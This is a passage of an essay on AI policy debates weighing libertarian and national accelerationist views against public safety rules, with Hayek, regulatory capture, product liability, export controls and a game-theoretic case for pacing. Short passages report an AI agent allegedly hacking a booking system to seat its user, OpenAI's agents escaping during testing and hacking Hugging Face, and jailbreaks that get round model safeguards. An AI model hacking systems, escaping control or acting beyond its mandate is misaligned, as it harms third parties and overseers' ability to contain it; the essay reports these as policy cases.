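Beff and bayeslord's second objection to control from the top is that the people in charge know too little about the society they regulate. Regulators use simple models to predict what a new rule will change, but society is a chaotic system that nobody observes in full. Information also loses accuracy as it travels up a hierarchy, and a mistake or a corrupt official at the top then affects everyone below. Even total surveillance wouldn't fix this, they argue, because officials would still have to reason with models simple enough for humans to follow.

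Regulators do make mistakes of this kind. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of catalytic converters, which were fitted to American cars to reduce emissions. The converters needed unleaded petrol, which cost more, so some drivers saved money by using leaded petrol. That ruined the converters, and Yandle reckoned those cars then polluted more than they would have if engineers had slightly modified the engines instead.

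But if, as the argument from chaos holds, nobody can predict how a complex society will respond to a regulation, then nobody, including its developer, can predict how society will respond to a powerful new AI system. One could conclude from this that everyone should go slowly.

Friedrich Hayek made a better version of the argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), one that doesn't depend on society being unpredictable. He observes that much useful knowledge is about particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is sailing half empty. The people on the spot have this knowledge, but it never reaches a planning board, because the board works from statistics that lump together things that differ in important ways. Prices pass on what people need to know. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less tin, though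 hardly any of them know why.

This is a strong reason not to let a ministry decide what AI is for. A hospital pharmacist or a farmer will find uses that no official would have listed. It is a weaker reason to do without safety standards. Hayek himself allows that a body of well-chosen experts may command the best scientific knowledge, and whether a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen is mostly a scientific question. (He adds that this only moves the difficulty to choosing the experts, and disputes over who should audit AI companies have since proved him right.)

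Prices also have to contain the relevant information. The price of tin rises because the people who use tin pay for it. If a new model slightly raises the chance of a pandemic, the people at risk are not part of any sale, so prices do not change.

A safety rule is different from a plan for the economy. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) Hayek accepted that a government could restrict poisonous substances without giving up on competition. Yandle's examples suggest that such rules should set a result and leave the method to the company. Regulators once made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every chimney, when a target for the whole plant would have achieved as much at far lower cost. Hayek's point about local knowledge applies here, because the plant managers knew which chimneys were cheap to clean.

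### Baptists and bootleggers

Even if regulators knew enough, accelerationists would still worry about whom they end up serving. Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to their own advantage, often by keeping competitors out. Yandle joined a White House council in 1976 expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many already knew it, and that people from the regulated industries sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

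In Yandle's famous explanation, Baptists support for moral reasons the laws that close bars on Sundays, and bootleggers support them because they sell liquor when the bars are shut. The Baptists supply the respectable argument, and the bootleggers supply money and organisation. Yandle's examples go back to Magna Carta, in which the weavers of London obtained a clause requiring all cloth in the kingdom to match the London dimensions, a technical standard they already met.

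Andreessen applied the model to AI in his 2023 a16z essay. His Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are companies that would profit if regulation shut out their rivals. "The problem with the Bootleggers is that they win," he writes. His main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were too big to fail but left them much larger. The example is weaker than he makes it sound, because several of those banks grew by taking over failing rivals in 2008, before the Act existed, and the largest banks now face stricter capital requirements than small ones.

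The model doesn't show that a rule is bad, either. Bootleggers would profit from Sunday closing whether or not it reduced drunkenness, and Andreessen concedes that the Baptists may sometimes be right. A better test is to compare what a rule costs newcomers with what it costs established companies, then ask whether a different rule could protect people just as well without favouring anyone.

Most of these accusations have been against Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). By August 2026 he was accusing its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks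 says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026) reports Amodei's own answer. He wrote that the rules Anthropic supports apply only to the most advanced models and exempt companies below certain levels of revenue or training expenditure. They would therefore slow Anthropic down and leave smaller rivals alone. This is a good answer for start-ups, but it is less reassuring for a company close to catching up with Anthropic, because that company would cross the threshold just as it became a serious competitor.

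The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, contrasts audits with lawsuits. Erickson discloses that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of it. An audit is a fixed cost. A $5 million audit, for example, would take half the revenue of a company with $10 million in sales, but 0.05% of the revenue of one with $10 billion. Liability grows with the harm a product does, so Erickson thinks it is fairer. But liability also affects companies differently depending on their size. A big company can afford better lawyers and can survive losing a lawsuit, while a small one may take more risks because it has little to lose.

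Critics can also look for self-interest among the companies that back open models. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* lists what these companies stand to gain: Nvidia sells the chips, Dell sells the machines, and Andreessen's firm invests in companies that use models or compete with them.

### What would restrain developers instead

Customers are the simplest restraint. A bank won't keep paying for a model that leaks account details, and a developer with a reputation for unreliable agents will lose business. This works best when buyers can see the fault and are the ones it hurts.

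Those customers can switch to an open-weight model if a company charges too much or makes its model lecture them. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarises Andreessen's plan for AI, under which open-source models would spread without barriers and governments would refuse to protect any cartel of large companies. Axios' *Who pays when AI strays* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta was putting competitive pressure on the leading companies with much cheaper models, including an open-weight one small enough for a laptop.

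Sacks defends even Chinese open-weight models on these grounds. He told a podcast in July 2026 that labelling them as tainted by intellectual property theft would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development. He said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". According to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he pointed out that the American companies Thinking Machines and Cursor had started from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data. Anyone can do this without sending data back to China.

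Open release is a good check on prices and on one company's power to decide what everybody's AI will say, but it is much less useful as a check on danger. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it, whereas nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Users can also train away the safeguards. Competition from open models may even weaken safety at companies with closed models, if their customers start to see safeguards as a nuisance they can avoid.

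Andreessen relies on existing criminal law to deal with deliberate misuse. Hacking, bank theft and making bioweapons are already crimes, and he wrote in 2023 that he knew of no proposed bad use of AI that wasn't already illegal. If someone found one, he said, legislators could ban it. American law has since developed roughly that way. The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid report.

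Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, though, and AI agents can do damage that nobody intended. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. A prosecutor would struggle to show that the user meant to commit a crime, and couldn't charge the software. The person who lost the place could still sue, which is why liability matters so much in this argument.

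### Sacks tells the companies to slow down by themselves

Sacks presented the libertarian position to the leading developers in September 2026. Amodei had just called for them to slow down together, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Amodei also wanted the government to mediate or at least permit the developers' discussions, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce.

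Sacks had left his White House post in March but still led the president's council of science advisers. He replied that these companies were the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told them to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law out of the way "so you can form a cartel". He also questioned whether METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, was independent enough of Anthropic to audit it. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes his other demand: "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability."

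Sacks went further in a Bloomberg interview, relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), where he called safety a company's basic duty and compared the requests to bargaining. He agreed with Lina Khan, who had led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, that developers should answer for unsafe products in court. He also said that transparency and auditing standards would be a good idea if the auditors had no ties to any AI company. These positions make him less libertarian than his post suggests. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", which helps explain why he thought ordinary law would be enough.

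People well to the left of Sacks shared his suspicion of the antitrust request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it "a ruse". Hayek would have been suspicious too, because he considered planning by organised industries a halfway house between central planning and competition, and called it monopoly.

Yet the companies had reason to worry about legal risk. On 21 September, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. The suit may well fail. Still, within days of Sacks advising the companies to agree not to build something, they were in court over an alleged agreement of that sort. Each company can lawfully slow down alone, but it would lose customers to the others. If all of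 them would prefer a slower race but none wants to drop out, competition gives them no way to get one.

Whether Sacks's complaint about approval holds depends on how Congress writes the law for AI, because approval need not replace liability. In the United States, patients can generally sue the maker of a brand-name drug over inadequate warnings even though regulators approved the label. But the Supreme Court has held that approval blocks many similar claims against makers of high-risk medical devices.

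### How product liability works

Product liability is the law that makes companies pay when their products injure people. Its effect on a developer depends on whether the victim has to prove carelessness. Under a negligence rule they do. Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, later expressed the idea as a formula. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose a round of testing would remove a 1% chance of causing $500 million of damage. The testing is worth $5 million. A developer who could have done it for $2 million and didn't is negligent. If it would have cost $8 million, skipping it was reasonable, and the victims bear the loss themselves.

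Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm from a defective product in both cases. It still wouldn't buy the $8 million test, but it now has an expected cost of $5 million to weigh against the profits from releasing the model. That may persuade it to wait or to release something safer. Negligence cases tend to concern how carefully a company did something more than whether it should have done it at all.

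Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that if American courts regard AI as socially useful, they are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Victims would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. By August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has also sued the company on product-liability grounds and opened a criminal investigation, according to The Capitol Forum's *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*.

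The same article describes the kind of evidence a negligence case might use. OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged the account of a person who later allegedly killed eight people at a school in British Columbia. Staff urged the company to intervene, but it decided not to. A court can examine a decision like that, but only after the shooting, and a plaintiff must still show that intervening would have made a difference.

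A new European Union directive applies strict product liability to software, including AI systems, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Judges can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect when one is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. These rules address one of the main obstacles to suing over AI, which is that outsiders often can't tell why a model did what it did.

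Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of personal data. If somebody else's agent wrecked a company's systems, the company would have to claim under another law. The directive also exempts free open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. If a business builds such software into a product that proves defective, the business is liable, not the software's original developers. Developers can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. This defence could cover many of the unexpected harms that frontier models cause.

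Sacks wants developers to face liability instead of an approval process. Constantin writes that Europe reached the same conclusion about liability, but Europe has added strict liability to the AI Act's requirements, and American courts may not hold developers strictly liable.

### Harms too large to sue over

The most serious objection to relying on liability concerns harm to people who never bought the product. Talking Points Memo describes the last quarter-century of big technology companies as a history of externalities, costs that fall on others and that the companies never pay. Liability is supposed to make companies pay these costs, but it works badly when the damage is spread thinly over millions of people or when nobody can trace it to a particular model.

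It also fails when the damage exceeds what the company owns. For example, suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, so society should want the developer to spend up to that much on removing the risk. But the developer can lose at most $500 billion, which makes its own expected loss at most $500 million a year. If it cares only about profit, it won't spend more than that on precautions. This problem remains even if the developer knows the danger precisely and the courts never make a mistake, and no court would exist to award damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

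Some libertarian economists reply that people are too quick to invoke externalities. A collection on Yandle's work from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, includes a chapter by Donald Boudreaux and Roger Meiners called "Externality: The Biggest Straw Man of Our Time". Economists in this tradition often draw on Ronald Coase, who showed in 1960 that people can settle a harm by private bargaining once the law has established their rights, provided that bargaining takes little time or money. That might work for a noisy factory and the doctor next door, but eight billion people can't negotiate with an AI company.

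A better reply is that regulators don't pay for the harm their mistakes cause either. An official may lose a career for approving a dangerous model but will probably never be blamed for the deaths caused by delaying a cure. Yandle noticed long ago that regulators minimise the harm to themselves, including the blame for a visible error. If Andreessen is right about how many lives AI could save, that bias could do enormous damage. This is a good argument for holding regulators to account, but a developer worth $500 billion still couldn't pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe.

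Gabriel Weil, a law professor who supports liability, has therefore proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse, so that a company pays for the risk of catastrophe while it still has money. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would be an obvious candidate for such damages. AI companies disagree about how far liability should reach. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI and Anthropic have backed opposing bills on liability for AI catastrophes.

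Lawmakers could also require developers to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect models and charge careless companies more, which would put a price on risks that currently have none. But they would struggle to price an event that has never happened, and no insurer could cover $10 trillion. In the 1950s private insurers would cover only a small part of what a nuclear accident might cost. In 1957 Congress capped the operators' liability and put public money behind part of the rest, while a government agency kept licensing the reactors. A law requiring insurance to train a frontier model would also be a safety standard chosen in advance by an authority, even if insurers wrote all the details.

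## The argument that the leading country sets the standards

Libertarian accelerationists don't want anyone to choose standards for AI in advance, but national accelerationists expect one country's choices to spread around the world anyway, and they want that country to be their own. They reason that AI systems carry the technical habits and values of the people who build them. In their view, the country with the largest AI ecosystem (its chips, models, software, developers and customers) will spread its systems furthest, and regulation makes that ecosystem smaller. They conclude that a country must build fast, sell widely and regulate little if it wants its standards to prevail.

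This argument centers on the White House's claim in *America's AI Action Plan* that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The White House expected the same country to gain the most economically and militarily.

### Why being early might matter

Suppose a health ministry has to choose between an American and a Chinese AI system. It scores the Chinese system at 12 for quality and the American one at 10. It also cares about popularity, because a widely used system comes with more trained staff and more compatible software. Say popularity is worth 5 points multiplied by a system's share of the market. If the American share is s and the Chinese system has the rest, the ministry buys American when

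10 + 5s > 12 + 5(1 − s)

and that is true when s is above 0.7. An American system with more than 70% of the market wins the contract despite being worse, and the sale raises its share for the next buyer. Economists call this a network effect. It explains why national accelerationists worry so much about who arrives first in countries that have yet to buy much AI.

If popularity is worth 1 point instead of 5, however, no market share can make up for the lower quality. Popularity matters a lot for chips, because developers who leave CUDA have to rewrite software. It probably matters less for language models, which many customers can swap by changing a few lines of code. The speed that matters here is also how fast customers adopt a system, and finishing the most advanced model a few months sooner may do little to increase it.

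Regulation doesn't always shrink an ecosystem. The White House blames slow AI adoption in fields such as health care partly on complicated rules and partly on a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. If a hospital can't tell which systems are safe, it may not buy any.

Any country big enough to win can use the argument. A planner in Beijing could make the same case for China, and if the American and Chinese governments both act on it, each gives the other a reason to hurry. A country too small to have the largest ecosystem should instead conclude from the same premises that it would do better to settle standards in a body like ISO, where its vote counts as much as America's.

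### From "We win, they lose" to the White House

In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Marc Andreessen dismissed most fears about AI but took one danger seriously, that China rather than the West would dominate AI worldwide. He wrote that the Chinese government sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to spread that use abroad. His answer was Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose", which became the argument's slogan.

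Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" is mostly libertarian. It warns about cartels and demands that open-source models be allowed to spread freely. To beat China, though, Andreessen wanted companies, scientists and governments to work together. He didn't discuss what would happen if the government and the companies disagreed.

Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz had dinner with Donald Trump in the summer of 2024, and soon afterwards explained on a podcast why they were backing him. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) reprints parts of the conversation. By Horowitz's account, Trump called AI "very scary" but said that "we absolutely have to win", because the world would be very bad if China won. Horowitz preferred this to the Biden White House's more complicated view. He compared regulating AI in advance to outlawing cars in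 case somebody builds one that goes 500 miles an hour. Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, thinks the two investors cared less about policy than about having a president who would meet with them.

Vice President JD Vance made the idea foreign policy in a speech to an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. His first of four points was that American AI would remain "the gold standard" worldwide and America the "partner of choice" for other countries (Roll Call, 2025). He argued that countries would win the AI future by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He also complained of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and said America "cannot and will not accept that" (The Japan Times, 2025).

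Vance also claimed that AI carries its maker's values. According to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he warned that foreign adversaries had used AI software to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech. More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not (AP, 2025).

The Action Plan draws heavily on this speech. It quotes Vance's warning that regulation could paralyse the technology, and repeats his phrase "gold standard", his opposition to ideological bias and his promise to protect workers. But in Paris, Vance used "gold standard" to mean little more than the best product. The Action Plan adds the stronger claim that whoever supplies most of the world's AI will also decide how it works.

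### What the White House planned

Exports were the main instrument. The White House wanted to sell every layer of American AI, from chips to finished applications, together with American standards, to any country that would join an American-led alliance. It argued that if America didn't supply these countries, its rivals would. Companies would form consortia and propose packages, the Commerce Department would choose among them, and federal bodies such as the Export-Import Bank would help close the deals.

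The White House expects members of the alliance to adopt American export controls on sensitive technology. It proposed using secondary tariffs, and a rule that applies American export law to some goods made abroad, against members that sell what America withholds.

In international bodies, the State and Commerce departments were to argue for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The White House complained that too many of these bodies had pushed "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, or had let Chinese companies influence them. This concern is hard to square with the view that the largest ecosystem sets the standards, because if it did so unaided, what the ITU published would hardly matter. China published a rival plan for global AI governance within days.

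The White House saw open-weight models as another way to spread American technology, because businesses and universities abroad can build on them without signing a contract. It left developers to decide whether to release a model. The government's job was to make computing power easier for start-ups and academics to get, and to encourage smaller companies to use open models.

The White House gave NIST much of the domestic work. It told the agency to bring companies, academics and officials together in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture so they could agree on national standards sooner, and to measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. This is standard-setting in the ordinary technical sense, and few libertarians would object as long as the standards stay voluntary.

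The administration's order to delete topics such as misinformation from NIST's risk framework is harder to reconcile with a hands-off approach. The order was itself a political choice about standards, which the administration objects to. The deletions don't prohibit anything, but where following the framework helps a company in court, as it does in Texas, removing a topic can give a careful company less reason to check for it.

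The White House promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. It also told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state rules obstruct the commission's work. The White House had reason to be careful, because three weeks earlier the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

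### What the government has done since

On the day the plan appeared, Trump signed an order creating the export programme. Each package must include chips and data-centre equipment, systems for handling data, models, security measures and applications. One stated goal of the order is the worldwide adoption of American standards, but it does not require packages to include them. Officials presumably expect other countries to adopt the standards by using the products.

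By July 2026 the Commerce Department had received 78 applications to its AI export programme, three times as many as it had estimated, though officials worried about having too few staff (IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026)). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November the department picked 33 consortia, including one with the software company Salesforce, and promised them priority in export reviews. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term.) Applications for help with particular export deals opened only on 30 November, so the programme has had no time to spread any standards.

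The AI Exports Program may never do much to extend America's reach if it mostly helps sales that would have happened anyway, such as Nvidia chips sold to a Gulf investor who was already going to buy them. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to treat the program as statecraft instead of a way to approve deals the industry already wanted. Countries with little money and a cheap Chinese offer are harder to win as customers.

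On the day it named the consortia, the Commerce Department also tightened its rules on selling AI chips to data centres abroad and required licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). There are security reasons for the restrictions, but a company outside the programme now faces more of them and has no promise of priority. Libertarians have warned about this kind of advantage for insiders since Yandle.

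In February 2026 CAISI began an initiative on standards for AI agents, meant to help agents from different makers work together securely. Companies are to lead the writing, while the government convenes them and promotes the results in international bodies. NIST has also been testing "zero drafts", early versions of a standard that its staff write with outside comments and then give to a private standards body. This could save months, but the other countries on an ISO committee would still vote on the standard.

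The federal campaign against state AI laws became much more aggressive in December 2025, when Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and to attach conditions to some broadband funding for states that had them. The law firm Lathrop GPM treats the administration's June 2026 order on frontier models as building on this one. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. He needs a court to strike it down or Congress to override it. States have continued to legislate, as the fight over liability in Illinois shows.

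Many libertarians favor a single national rule because a small company can't afford to comply with fifty different sets of state laws. But American states are fairly close to the competing jurisdictions that the founders of e/acc wanted, and federal pre-emption would end that competition. The best reply is that a large state's rules affect everyone, since a developer can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas. That is a stronger argument against state laws about how to train a model than against laws about how a local hospital or employer uses one.

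### Where the two camps part

For a while, none of this seemed to divide accelerationists. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed Vance's speech as a vision of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try things without asking first (*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*). Both camps opposed the European approach, the Biden administration's order on AI and most of the safety rules that states were proposing.

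Libertarians want fast AI development because it serves customers, and they consider foreign customers as good as domestic ones. National accelerationists want it because it helps one country beat another. When a sale abroad would strengthen a rival country, or a company won't supply what the government wants, libertarians side with the company and national accelerationists side with the state.

The same division appears in the views of individuals such as David Sacks. He was one of three officials who signed the Action Plan, which supported American open models and provided for tests of Chinese ones. A year later he was defending those Chinese models as something American start-ups could build on. The two positions are only partly compatible, because an American product built on a Chinese model strengthens the American ecosystem by one measure and the Chinese ecosystem by another.

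Two disputes in 2026 forced accelerationists to choose.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The first dispute concerned whose values American AI should reflect. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

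No libertarian would have objected if the Pentagon had switched suppliers because it disliked the terms. The designation went further, because it also restricts what defence contractors may use in their work for the military. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Action Plan before he left the White House, was among its harshest critics. He thought the government was trying to destroy a company for refusing to give way in a contract dispute.

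Defenders of the designation have a serious argument. If AI matters as much to national power as the White House believes, voters may not want a private company to decide which lawful military operations it will support, because they can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. However, this argument is about who should be in charge, and is no reason to think that the designation helped America develop AI faster or led more countries to imitate it. In the short run, the designation deprived the US government of one of the country's most capable models.

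Courts have disagreed about the designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's view that the danger lay in Anthropic's ability to influence its own models.

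Foreign governments can use the same reasoning. If a developer is a risk to the Pentagon because it can alter its model, it is also a risk to a ministry in Jakarta, which also has to worry about what Washington might order the developer to do. American officials give much the same warning about Chinese suppliers. Meanwhile, EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic might be among the companies chosen for the export programme.

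### The restrictions of June 2026

The second dispute was over who may use the newest models. It began with an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and to work with officials to select those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

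All of this was voluntary. Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, still saw a sharp change, since the administration had come to office promising to interfere less with developers.

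Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power to impose an export licence requirement on two models that Anthropic had released on 9 June. These were Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the requirement covered foreign nationals both there and abroad. Fortune (2026) reported that it also applied to Anthropic's own staff who were not citizens. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everybody.

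Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The official worry was that users could get round Fable's safeguards and have it look for software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model.

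OpenAI's case was less formal, and accounts of it differ. OpenAI announced on 26 June that, at the government's request, it was starting with "a small group of trusted partners" whose participation it had shared with officials (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). O'Brien reported that only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use the model. Quartz (2026) described a "government-curated access list" that went beyond the voluntary order, and noted that CAISI had carried out the evaluation. In July CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating who got the latest models, but a White House official told CNBC that the government does not give approvals (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

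Anthropic faced a binding licence requirement, and OpenAI received a request that it would have been unwise to refuse. Neither was a published standard. A developer could not have learned from the June order which abilities would bring an export ban or what would get the ban lifted. OpenAI said the process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them.

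Politicians and security experts were blunter. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that officials were deciding "company by company" with no law, process or oversight. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, had reviewed an analysis of the research behind the ban and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that, for a government that wants to beat China, the ban was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". Combs (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*, reported swift opposition to what he called an abrupt shift in policy.

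Stamos's complaint is based on the administration's own standard, Vance's promise that America would be the partner of choice. For eighteen days, foreign companies that had chosen two of the newest American models could not use them. US officials cannot switch off an open-weight Chinese model that a company in São Paulo already has on its own servers. A buyer who remembers what happened in June may therefore accept a somewhat worse model. In the health ministry example, reliability would be another criterion on which America did badly.

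Yet a national accelerationist can defend the restrictions, if not the way officials carried them out. Someone who believes that AI decides which country is strongest will not leave every release to a company's judgement, just as they would not let Nvidia sell chips to any buyer. Sacks blamed Anthropic for alarming Washington about Mythos, but he conceded that there was "some truth" in its warnings about the model's hacking abilities. The more seriously a government takes the idea of an AI race, the more reason it has to control the companies in it, which libertarians who had helped elect Trump to keep the state out of AI should perhaps have expected.

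The ban did lead to work on a new safety standard. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. They would score each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important models and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. If other developers adopt the scale, it will be because private companies created it to avoid another order like the one of 12 June.

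### Trump's position in autumn 2026

On 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, Trump said that America was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He was speaking at a golf tournament on his course in Ireland, according to the Associated Press report carried in ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He acknowledged that "we can put guardrails" on the technology but gave no details, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who, he said, were bringing up things that wouldn't happen. He suggested that winning would itself help to deal with the risks.

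That belief is simpler than the one in the Action Plan, in which the White House argued in 2025 that the leading country would gain the power to set standards. Trump didn't say what the winner would gain, or how a country would know that the race was over and it could be careful. He has also been inconsistent about leaving companies alone. In the same month he had technology executives sign the voluntary framework for regulating themselves, and in June he had suggested that the government might own part of the leading AI companies and give "pieces" of them to the public.

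## The case for public rules and a slower pace

Supporters of public rules think the AI race itself adds to the danger, whoever wins, so they reject Trump's idea that winning it would help to deal with the risks. They want a public authority to set safety standards before companies build the most capable systems. Few of them oppose AI itself. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells some of the leading models, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He recalled in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He understands Andreessen's point about the harm delay can do, but he still wants to slow down.

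### Why act before a system exists

When OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, one of the companies they hacked was Hugging Face, which hosts open models and hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. A court can make a developer pay for that kind of damage afterwards, but that doesn't replace getting permission first. A company that wants to build a chemical plant needs a permit even if it could afford to pay the neighbours for an explosion. A rule that applied only to products on sale might not have covered OpenAI's agents, because they escaped during testing.

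*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) builds on this idea of permission. Its supporters include the technology institute of the AFL-CIO trade unions, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, which rarely campaign together. The text in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and there is "strong public buy-in". It also calls for "pre-development review" of highly autonomous systems that people may be unable to control.

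Competition is another reason for public rules, because it punishes a careful company. Suppose two developers each choose whether to pace or race. If both pace, each gets 10 points. If both race, each gets 4, because the danger is greater. A developer that races alone gets 7, and the one it leaves behind gets nothing. A developer who thinks its rival will pace with probability p should pace too when

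10p > 7p + 4(1 − p)

and that is true when p is above 4/7, or about 57%. With five rivals, any one of which could spoil the slowdown, each would have to be about 89% likely to hold back.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang (2026), argues that the AI race is what game theorists call a stag hunt. The name comes from a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. On this view, all the developers would prefer to cooperate, so they need only a good reason to trust each other.

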